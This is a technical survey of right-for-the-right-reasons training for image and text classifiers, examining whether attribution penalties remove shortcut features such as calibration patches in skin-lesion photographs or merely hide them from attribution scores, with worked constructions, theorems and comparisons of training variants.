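# Whether models still use shortcuts after right-for-the-right-reasons training: the evidence from shifted test data

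## Shortcuts, attribution and the right-for-the-right-reasons penalty

Right-for-the-right-reasons training is meant to teach a classifier (a model that sorts inputs such as photographs or documents into classes) to ignore features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Ordinary training uses only the labels. This method adds a penalty that raises the training loss when the marked features score highly under an attribution method, a procedure that scores how important each input feature is to one prediction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed the original version, usually shortened to RRR, and a family of variants followed. In late 2026, researchers were still testing whether the penalty stops models from depending on shortcuts or only changes the attribution scores.

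### Shortcuts, and why accuracy misses them

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs that researchers use to train cancer classifiers. Many photographs show a coloured patch, an elliptical calibration chart near the mole. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The rule "patch means benign" therefore always holds in the archive, but it would be dangerous in a clinic, where a patch can just as well lie next to a melanoma.

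The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. The lesion is the core feature. Papers in this area also use the terms "confounder", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour", often loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any input feature that is not relevant to the intended task. Under its definition, a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. It is more convenient here to call the feature a shortcut whether or not a model uses it, because the dispute is about whether models use it.

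Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, not on the pixels. If the task were to detect calibration charts, the patch would be the core feature and the mole would be clutter. The labels don't specify which feature the model should use, so ordinary training doesn't favour the lesion. The model often learns to rely on the patch, which is easier to learn and less noisy than the look of a malignant mole. To prevent this, somebody has to specify which features are relevant.

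The usual check on a classifier does not show whether it relies on a shortcut. Researchers split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. The rest is an in-distribution test set, in which the shortcut predicts the label just as it did in training, so a model that relies on patches scores well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a small network trained to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, each shape always appeared in the same two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance accuracy when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Shape, location and even the number of white pixels would all have solved the original test, so its scores could not be used to determine which one the network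 had learned.

To separate the rules, researchers need a shifted test set, where the link between shortcut and label is randomised, reversed or removed. Nauta and colleagues made several from the skin images. Their classifier, a standard VGG16 image network with ordinary training, correctly identified 75.0% of the benign moles in the full test set, but only 53.7% when they excluded photographs with patches. Some of that gap may exist because moles photographed with patches are easier to classify. When they painted artificial skin over the patches in the same photographs, accuracy on those images fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, so the classifier was using the patches but could often classify the moles correctly without them.

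Pasting patches next to malignant lesions did far more damage, cutting the share of cancers that the classifier recognised from 88.6% to 19.1%. The shortcut probably does not account for the whole drop. A second classifier, retrained on images with the patches painted out, had little chance to learn that patches mean benign, yet the share it recognised also fell, from 83.9% to 51.2%.

When a dataset divides its test examples into groups, worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. For this skin classifier, that group is benign moles without a patch, at 53.7%. Because natural shortcuts are hard to control, benchmark makers often insert one on purpose, called a decoy, such as a grey square in the corner of a handwritten digit image.

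### Attribution

Researchers in this area first used attribution to find shortcuts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words they found to be important to the classifier included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

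Let $F$ be a network's output for one class, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. Attribution methods differ in how they compute these numbers, and several do not use a baseline.

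The cheapest score is the input gradient,

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. For an image it takes roughly the effort of one extra prediction to compute the gradient for every pixel at once. It describes the model at a single point, however, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-line function for which that is too little: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only feature there is receives no credit.

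Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the one-line example the average slope along the way is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, exactly the change in output. This holds in general and goes by the name of completeness:

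$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The baseline determines what completeness guarantees about a shortcut. If the baseline is the same photograph with the patch painted over, only the patch pixels differ, so their scores must add up to the patch's full effect on the output. With the usual black baseline, completeness constrains only the sum of the scores over all pixels.

Five other methods recur in the experiments.

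- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their average gradient and sums them into a coarse heat map of the regions that favour a class.
- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides random subsets of words or image regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, whose coefficients serve as the scores.
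- Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, covers one part of the image at a time with a grey square and records how the output changes.
- Contextual decomposition, which *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) introduced for text models, splits the output into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder.
- Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning, estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were absent or slightly different.

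### The RRR loss

Ross and colleagues turned attribution from a diagnostic into a training signal. A person supplies a mask, an annotation for each example that marks which input features are irrelevant; for the skin images it would cover the patch. The training loss then contains an attribution penalty, a term that grows with the attribution falling on the marked features. In full, RRR minimises

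$$
\begin{aligned}
L(\theta, X, y, A) = {} & -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \\
& + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^{2} \\
& + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The index $n$ runs over training examples, $d$ over features and $k$ over classes. $X$ contains the inputs, and $x_{nd}$ is feature $d$ of example $n$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability for that class, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. The sum of the log probabilities of all classes for example $n$ is $s_n = \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}$. The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise.

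The top line is cross-entropy, the standard loss for wrong answers. The bottom line is weight decay, a common way to keep parameters small. The attribution penalty is between them. It takes the input gradient of the summed log probabilities, keeps only the marked features, and squares the result so that positive and negative gradients are penalized equally. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the attribution penalty and the weight decay, respectively.

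Using log probabilities keeps the penalty effective on confident predictions. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of one and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, so a penalty on it would have little effect on confident predictions. The gradient of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, which keeps its size when the model is confident and vanishes only at even odds. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

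One could also try to enlarge the gradients on the core feature, but Ross and colleagues decided against it for two reasons. In many models, the gradient on a relevant feature should be small when the input lies far from the decision boundary (the border where the predicted class changes), and nobody knows in advance how large it should be elsewhere. The gradient on an irrelevant feature, by contrast, should be zero. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) adds that people usually find it easier to point out a wrong reason than to specify the right one, and that rewarding attention to the right region does not stop a model from also using the shortcut. The penalty is limited too, because it discourages one wrong reason but the model can still learn another.

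Each example can have its own mask, which suits a patch whose position varies. An example without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred this soft penalty to deleting the marked features because human masks can be imprecise.

The penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$, is hard to choose. The usual method is to pick the value with the best accuracy on validation data, but this fails when those data contain the same shortcut as the training data. "Right for the Right Reasons" recommends raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are roughly equal in size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of its experiments. If $\lambda_1$ is far larger, the cross-entropy has little effect and the model does no better than guessing.

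### The premise

These methods assume that explanations accurately describe the model. Ross and colleagues write that if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", then constraining them to fit expert knowledge "should cause its underlying behavior to more closely match that knowledge too". *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalises contextual decomposition instead of gradients, but also introduces its loss with the words "assuming a truthful explanation method". Friedrich and colleagues say they take the correctness of attribution methods for granted, while calling it an open topic. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tries to make the assumption hold by penalising attribution throughout a region around each training example, arguing that scores at a single point are noisy.

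Input gradients are faithful in the sense that they give the model's exact response to an infinitesimal change at the training example, but adding a patch to a photograph or removing one is a large change. Ross and colleagues themselves note that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary.

One experiment by Ross and colleagues shows why the kind of evidence matters. They built 5 by 5 pixel images that two rules classified equally well, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the model learned the corner rule every time. When the corners were masked as irrelevant and the penalty was strong enough, it switched to the top-row rule, though it mixed the two rules across a wide range of intermediate settings. But Ross and colleagues tracked this switch through the input gradients, which the penalty directly reduces.

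Their other experiment avoids this circularity because it tests the model's predictions rather than its gradients. They attached four measurements of iris flowers to medical records from a breast-cancer dataset, so that the flower measurements helped predict the label. After ordinary training, average accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements in the test data and 81% without them. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them.

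Suppose someone trains a skin classifier with the penalty, then adds, deletes or recolours patches in the test photographs. If the predictions don't change over the range of changes tested, training has removed the shortcut. If the predictions change even though the penalised attribution method gives the patch little or no score, the shortcut is hidden. If they change and the score is still high, the penalty has failed. A heat map from the penalised method looks equally clean whether the shortcut is removed or hidden.

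Whether constraining a model's attributions stops it from using shortcuts has to be tested for each method and dataset. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on images of clothing with inserted shortcuts. Training objectives that constrain attributions raised the share of attribution falling on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, and accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

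## How a penalty can be satisfied while the shortcut still drives predictions

The RRR penalty adds up the squared slopes of the model's output with respect to each masked feature at each training example. It is zero whenever all those slopes are zero, even if the output varies with the masked features away from the training examples. A model can therefore have zero penalty and still change its prediction when the shortcut changes by a realistic amount.

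### A staircase on the decoy digits

Ross and colleagues built a decoy benchmark from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They put a 4 by 4 pixel grey swatch in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the swatch beside digit $y$ has shade $255 - 25y$ on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a 0 comes with a white swatch and a 9 with a dark grey swatch of shade 30. In the test images, the shade is random. The mask covers the swatch.

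Let $s$ be the shade of the swatch and consider the function

$$h(s) = 9 - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{9}\Big[\max(0,\, s-10-25j) - \max(0,\, s-25-25j)\Big].$$

The graph of $h$ is a staircase. Within 5 grey levels of each of the ten training shades, $h$ is constant and equal to the digit. Between adjacent shades, it moves to the neighbouring digit along a ramp 15 levels wide. A neural network can represent this easily, because a rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes each $\max(0, \cdot)$ term and the staircase needs 18 of them. The network that Ross and colleagues trained had 50 in its first layer. The network doesn't have to locate the swatch, because the four corners are otherwise almost always black and adding up their pixels gives the shade.

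The staircase becomes a classifier if class $k$ gets the score $20\,(k\,h(s) - k^2/2)$ and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The probability of class $k$ is then proportional to $e^{-10(h(s)-k)^2}$. On every training image the correct digit gets more than 99.9%, so the cross-entropy is close to zero. By the chain rule, the slope of any log probability with respect to a swatch pixel contains the factor $h'(s)$, which is zero at all ten shades. The attribution penalty is therefore exactly zero, and raising $\lambda_1$ makes no difference.

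The classifier nevertheless depends only on the swatch. Repainting the swatch beside a 7 from shade 80 to shade 180 changes the prediction to 3, and shuffling the ten shades at random among the test images reduces accuracy to about 10%. The penalty does not detect this dependence at all, even though RRR uses log probabilities. Log probabilities keep the penalty from fading when a model is confident, but in this classifier the scores themselves are flat.

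The construction depends on gaps in the training data. If the training shades filled the whole range from 30 to 255, a function that was flat at every shade would be constant, and the model could not use the shortcut. The decoy digits leave gaps of 25 levels between shades. The coloured patches in the skin-lesion archive leave a much wider gap, because a photograph either has a patch or doesn't. Photographs without a patch also have no mask, so they add nothing to the penalty. A model can keep using the patch with a single ramp in its output, anywhere between the colour of skin and the colour of the patch.

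### Cancellation in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients adds up slopes along the line from a baseline to the input, so it can pick up ramps that the slope at the input misses. Suppose the output is a sum $g(x) + h(s)$ of a part that depends on the core feature and a part that depends on the swatch. With a black baseline, the swatch's score is

$$s\int_0^1 h'(as)\,da = h(s) - h(0).$$

For the staircase, $h(0) = 9$, so the score is $y - 9$, which is $-9$ for a 0 and $-2$ for a 7. It is zero only for a 9, whose shade lies on the same step as black. A penalty on integrated gradients would therefore be far from zero on this staircase for nine of the ten digits. (The ramps have to be steep slopes rather than vertical jumps, because completeness requires a continuous function.)

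It is easier to fool integrated gradients when the shortcut and the core feature interact. Take

$$f(x, s) = s\,(3x^2 - 1),$$

where $x$ is the core feature and $s$ the shortcut, and suppose that $x = 1$ on every training example. The output there is $2s$, so the shortcut alone decides it. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, the path to the input passes through the points $(a, as)$ as $a$ runs from 0 to 1, and the two scores are

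$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{IG}_s &= s\int_0^1 (3a^2 - 1)\,da = s\,(1 - 1) = 0, \\
\mathrm{IG}_x &= \int_0^1 6a^2 s\,da = 2s .
\end{aligned}
$$

The slope in $s$ is negative until $a$ reaches about 0.58 and positive afterwards, and the two stretches cancel exactly. Completeness holds, since the scores add up to $2s$, which equals the change in output. But the core feature's score is the full $2s$, so a penalty on the shortcut's score is zero.

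A different attribution method or baseline would reveal that this function uses the shortcut. The input gradient with respect to $s$ is 2 at every training example, so RRR would penalise it. Integrated gradients would also attribute the full $2s$ to the shortcut if the baseline were $(1, 0)$, which removes only the shortcut from the input.

Both methods fail on an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose. The function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. Because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole path, integrated gradients credits it with all of the output. If $x_2$ is the shortcut, its score and its gradient at the input are both zero, yet setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the division of credit as partly a matter of taste. Another method, which averages each feature's effect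 over the possible orders of switching the features on, gives each feature half the credit.

*Null importance* (2026) states that a feature's integrated gradient is zero if the function is constant in that feature along the path. It can also be zero when the function varies with the feature, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. The paper treats this as a limit on what can be inferred from a zero score, and does not claim that cancellation is common in applications.

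*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's attribution score can be zero even when the model responds to that feature near the input being explained. More generally, for any score and any pattern of response to the feature near that input, some model has both. The result covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and is also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both such methods. The proof requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can. Therefore, no test based on the score alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether a model responds to the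 feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient passes this test if the changes are small enough. For the staircase, the changes must be smaller than 5 grey levels, but neighbouring digits are 25 levels apart.

They then tried several methods on image networks that had not been trained to hide anything. The task was to identify the pixels that changed the output most when varied by up to a tenth of their range. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all did about as well as guessing. A single pixel is a very small part of an image, so this experiment is weaker evidence about swatches and patches than about fine detail in heat maps.

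### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth function

Flatness at the training examples is not enough if the function can bend quickly between them. Heo, Piratla and colleagues illustrated this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) with points in a plane. The horizontal coordinate was the core feature and the vertical one was irrelevant, so a good classifier would have vertical boundaries between the classes. When they trained a three-layer network with the RRR penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was almost vertical near every training point but curved overall, so moving a point up or down could still change its predicted class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. A network trained to keep its predictions stable when the vertical coordinate varied over an interval produced nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

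Their first theorem describes the same effect for a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. They assume two features, of which $x_2$ is the shortcut, and a correlation between the function's values at inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ of

$$k(x, \tilde x) = \exp\!\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i - \tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ determines how quickly the function can vary along feature $i$. Function values one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales. Each $1/\theta_i^2$ follows a gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ means a smooth function.

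Heo and colleagues fit this process to the labels and add one more observation per training example, namely that the slope in $x_2$ is zero there. This is RRR with the penalty fully satisfied. Theorem 1 then says that when the shortcut changes by $\delta$,

$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for "of the order of". Making the right-hand side small requires a small $\alpha/\beta$, in other words a very smooth function. One could in principle smooth the function along the shortcut only. Heo and colleagues point out that a deep network has no separate setting for each input feature, so in practice one has to smooth everything.

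The theorem is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes that $\delta$ is far smaller than the distance, along the shortcut, to any training example. The right-hand side also can't be positive for every dataset, since changing the sign of all the labels changes the sign of the fitted function and so of the difference on the left. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of remaining dependence on the shortcut, and is best read as showing how that dependence scales with smoothness.

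Theorem 2 concerns robust training, in which the model has to keep classifying correctly while the masked features vary. Under the same assumptions,

$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in the shortcut, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest value of the function. $C$, which measures gaps in coverage, is the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest one on which training has made the loss small. Good coverage can therefore limit the change in the function's value without extra smoothing, but Heo and colleagues warn that it gets harder to achieve as the mask covers more features.

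Their appendix extends the argument to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, which is closer to the models people actually train. The expression $\max(0, s) - \max(0, s-1)$ shows the idea. At $s = 2$ both units are active and their slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero. At $s = 0$ both are off, and the output has dropped from 1 to 0. (Each ramp of the digit staircase is a pair like this.) In the general case the gradient on the masked features is zero at each training example because the active units cancel, and a change in the shortcut can switch some of them off, or others on, and break the cancellation. With $w$ for the weights into the hidden units and $v$ for the weights out of them, the appendix finds that moving the masked features by $\Delta x$ from a training example changes the output by an amount of the order of

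$$\left(\lVert v\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2\right)\lVert \Delta x\rVert .$$

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it directly reduces the factor in brackets. However, the last step of the proof gives only an upper limit, so large weights allow a hidden shortcut but do not guarantee one.

### When the gradient changes quickly nearby

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* explains the weakness of RRR through curvature. Suppose the slope in the shortcut is $g$ at a training example and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the shortcut then moves by $d$, the output changes by at most

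$$|g|\,d + \tfrac12 L d^2 .$$

RRR reduces $g$ but doesn't directly reduce $L$. The second term grows with the square of the distance, so it matters most for large changes such as adding or removing a patch.

The paper calls a network's gradient fragile if it differs greatly between an input and other points in a small ball around it. With ordinary training on decoy digits, its measure of fragility in the masked region was 497, and RRR reduced this to 4.4. But on skin images with inserted decoys, RRR reduced it only from 6,742 to 5,763, and on photographs of plant leaves it rose from 4,011 to 4,520. These figures are upper bounds, and the method used to calculate them tends to overestimate, so the true variation may be much smaller. Still, they suggest that a gradient can be small at the training examples but change rapidly around them. The paper also notes from earlier work that gradient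 maps can change drastically without a matching change in predictions.

A formula based on curvature at a single point still can't detect the staircase, because the staircase's slope and all its higher derivatives are zero at shade 80. Reaching a ramp requires comparing gradients across a region more than 5 grey levels wide.

This is the case for penalising the largest gradient anywhere in a region, as *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* proposes. If the gradient never exceeds $\delta^*$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of the example, moving from the example to any point in that region cannot change the output by more than $\delta^*\varepsilon$. The paper derives a looser limit, $\delta^*\varepsilon(1 + \varepsilon/2)$, from the claim that a bounded gradient implies a bounded second derivative. That claim is false in general, since a function with small, rapid ripples can have a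 small gradient and a very large second derivative. But the argument needs only the simpler limit, which follows from the mean value theorem. This limit is not guaranteed outside the region, so the region has to be as wide as the changes one expects at test time.

### Flattening the core feature too

Weight decay is the usual way to get the smooth function that RRR may need, but it shrinks the weights that respond to the core feature, such as a mole, along with those that respond to the shortcut, such as a patch. Heo and colleagues call the result over-smoothing, and they observed that the penalty itself can also cause it. The penalty depends on the absolute size of the gradient on the masked features, so a network can lower the penalty by responding less to everything, which leaves the patch just as important relative to the mole.

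One experiment checked whether a network could satisfy the RRR penalty and still use the shortcut, using a harder version of the decoy digits in which the decoy fills half the image. The median gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 in the RRR network, against 6.7 in a network trained for robustness over intervals. By that measure, RRR had suppressed the decoy far better. But RRR had also reduced the gradient on the digit, so the gradient on the decoy was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, compared with a twentieth in the robust network.

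*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports a similar pattern on the skin-lesion photographs with patches. RRR reduced fragility from 0.42 to 0.0017 in the masked region and from 0.45 to 0.002 in the rest of the image. The paper concludes that the model had become insensitive to both regions and had learned poorly from both.

Weight decay may cause much of the improvement that researchers credit to the penalty. In another of the paper's experiments on decoy digits, accuracy on the worst-classified digit fell quickly for RRR and several related methods when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. Changing the share of training images that had masks made no visible difference. If the masks had taught these networks to ignore the swatch, having fewer of them should have lowered accuracy. This was one fairly easy dataset, though, and the share of masks mattered slightly more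 on the skin images with inserted decoys.

### What training finds in practice

The examples above show that a hidden shortcut can exist at zero penalty, but not that training produces one. The staircase classifier and a network that uses only the handwriting can both bring the cross-entropy and the attribution penalty close to zero. Only the weight decay term of the RRR loss is then left to separate them, and beyond that the result depends on which solution the optimiser reaches. Weight decay penalises the weights the staircase needs to put its 18 bends in the right places, but it also penalises the weights needed to recognise handwriting.

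The evidence so far is mixed. Ross and colleagues used very light weight decay ($\lambda_2 = 0.0001$), yet their penalised network did as well on randomly shaded swatches as the same architecture did on ordinary digits, so it had not learned a staircase. The unsmoothed network on Heo and colleagues' toy data bent between the training points, much as the theory allows. The clothing experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues showed that the maps are a poor guide to which outcome has occurred.

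Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model many times on altered inputs and record what changes.

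## Variants of the training method and what each one constrains

Several successors to RRR run the model on altered inputs during training as well as testing. Others still penalise a score at each training example and change only which score they penalise. Some methods act on the network's internal activations. The simplest methods edit the training images and leave the loss unchanged.

In the formulas below, $m$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry, so $m \odot v$ keeps the masked entries of $v$ and sets the rest to zero. A formula that doesn't include the ordinary loss gives only the penalty that training adds to that loss.

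### Other scores at the training example

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, applied the idea to medical scans. Their mask covers everything outside the lesion, so the annotator only has to outline the lesion and needn't know what the shortcut is. The penalty is

$$\left\lVert m \odot \frac{\partial \hat y_1}{\partial x} \right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\hat y_1$ is the output for the unhealthy class. A second version replaces $\hat y_1$ with the gap between the two outputs, $|\hat y_1 - \hat y_0|$, on the grounds that a feature which moves both together does no harm. If the outputs are raw scores, before the softmax, the second version is safer, because only the gap affects the predicted probability. A network could satisfy the first version by keeping $\hat y_1$ flat and letting a scanner artefact lower $\hat y_0$.

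Any differentiable attribution method can take the gradient's place. Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), write the general penalty as

$$\sum_i m_i \left(\frac{a_i}{\max_j |a_j|}\right)^{2},$$

where $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ for the labelled class. With Grad-CAM scores this becomes a Grad-CAM penalty, a type of method that Friedrich and colleagues list as RRR-G. Dividing by the largest score means that a network can't lower the penalty just by responding less to everything, as it can with RRR. It can, however, lower the penalty by responding more strongly to the core feature and leaving its response to the shortcut unchanged.

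Grad-CAM's last step sets negative values to zero, so if a skin classifier treats the patch as evidence against "malignant" rather than for "benign", the map for "benign" may not show the patch. Each cell of a late layer also responds to a wide area of the image, so some of the patch's influence can show up outside the mask.

Rieger and colleagues call their method CDEP, for contextual decomposition explanation penalization. It adds

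$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S} \left\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \right\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the part of the output that the decomposition credits to feature group $S$ of example $i$, and $e_{i,S}$ is the value a person wants it to have, which is zero for a shortcut. Because the penalty applies to groups, it can express more than "ignore this region". For digits whose colour gives away the label, Rieger and colleagues set the target for every single pixel to zero, so that only combinations of pixels, and hence shapes, could count.

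CDEP also needs less memory than a gradient penalty. Minimising a gradient requires differentiating it again, which more than doubles the memory needed, whereas CDEP computes its decomposition during the forward pass. CDEP's weakness is that the penalty acts only on $\beta$, so it misses anything the decomposition assigns to the remainder, which may include joint effects of the patch and the mole.

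Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, added influence functions to the penalty. Their method, RBR, multiplies the input gradient by an influence function to account for how the model would change if the training input changed. They report that RBR corrects a classifier in considerably less time than input gradients do. Each update is slower, though. Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2024), measured 7.3 updates per second with RBR on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, against 12.5 with RRR and 38.5 with ordinary training. On a larger network, RBR ran out of memory.

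Influence functions also poorly predict how removing a training example would change a retrained model. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined why in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, and found that most of the causes could be fixed, but not the fading of an example's influence as training continues. A penalty based on influence functions might still be useful despite these poor predictions, but multiplying by the input gradient brings back RRR's problem, since the product is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

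HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) rewards attention to relevant regions instead. It penalises the model when its ranking of regions by importance disagrees with a person's. A lesion can rank first, however, while the patch comes second and still affects the prediction. The gap is even plainer in another reward that Rao and colleagues tested,

$$-\frac{1}{\sum_i r_i}\sum_i r_i \log \hat a_i ,$$

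where $r_i$ is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 otherwise, and $\hat a_i$ is the positive part of the score divided by its maximum. A map that gives every pixel the top score, patch included, has a loss of exactly zero. Rao and colleagues proposed maximising the share of positive attribution inside the relevant region, which does put pressure on the patch, though only where the patch scores positively.

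### Predictions under altered shortcuts

For each example, the robust training that Heo and colleagues propose minimises

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m),\, y\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the loss after the most damaging change in which no masked feature moves by more than $\kappa$. Finding that change exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they tried three approximations:

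- Avg-Ex adds Gaussian noise to the masked features several times and averages the loss. It is simple, but random noise seldom comes close to the worst case.
- PGD-Ex searches for the worst case by projected gradient descent. It moves the masked features in small steps that raise the loss, and pulls back any that leave the allowed range. Heo and colleagues used seven steps and gained little from more. The search can miss the worst case, so a low loss guarantees nothing.
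- IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each masked feature with the interval from $x_i - \kappa$ to $x_i + \kappa$ and passes the intervals through the network, which gives a range for each class score that is certain to contain every reachable value. Training then uses the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all the others. The method copes badly with large networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for those with fewer than four layers.

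These methods can detect a function that is flat at the training examples and changes further away, but only if $\kappa$ is large enough. When the whole swatch moves by 8 grey levels, the staircase classifier still gives the correct digit a probability above 99%, so the staircase would barely raise the training loss. At 25 levels, the swatch can take on the next digit's shade, and the prediction becomes wrong.

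On the skin-lesion images, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training. IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long, about the same as RRR.

Perturbing the masked features works less well when there are many of them and each reveals the label. Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues shows this for linear regression. Suppose that $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target $y$ exactly, and that the one core feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear model weights each feature by its precision, the inverse of its noise variance, which gives

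$$w_{\text{each shortcut}} = \frac{1}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $K = 10$ and a single shortcut feature, the core feature gets 91% of the weight. If the shortcut fills half of a 28 by 28 image, $D$ is 392 and the core feature gets 2.5%. The noise in each pixel is independent, so averaging over hundreds of pixels cancels most of it and reveals the label almost perfectly. The proof also leaves out the loss on the unaltered examples. Including it with equal weight would lower the core feature's share further, to $K/(2D+K)$.

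The dilution occurs because the noise is independent across copies. If every copy shifted by the same random amount, averaging them wouldn't reduce the noise, and the shortcut's total weight would be $1/(1+K)$ for any number of copies. An exact worst-case search in this linear model would move all the copies together. The proposition is therefore a reason for caution about random noise and about searches that fall well short of the worst case.

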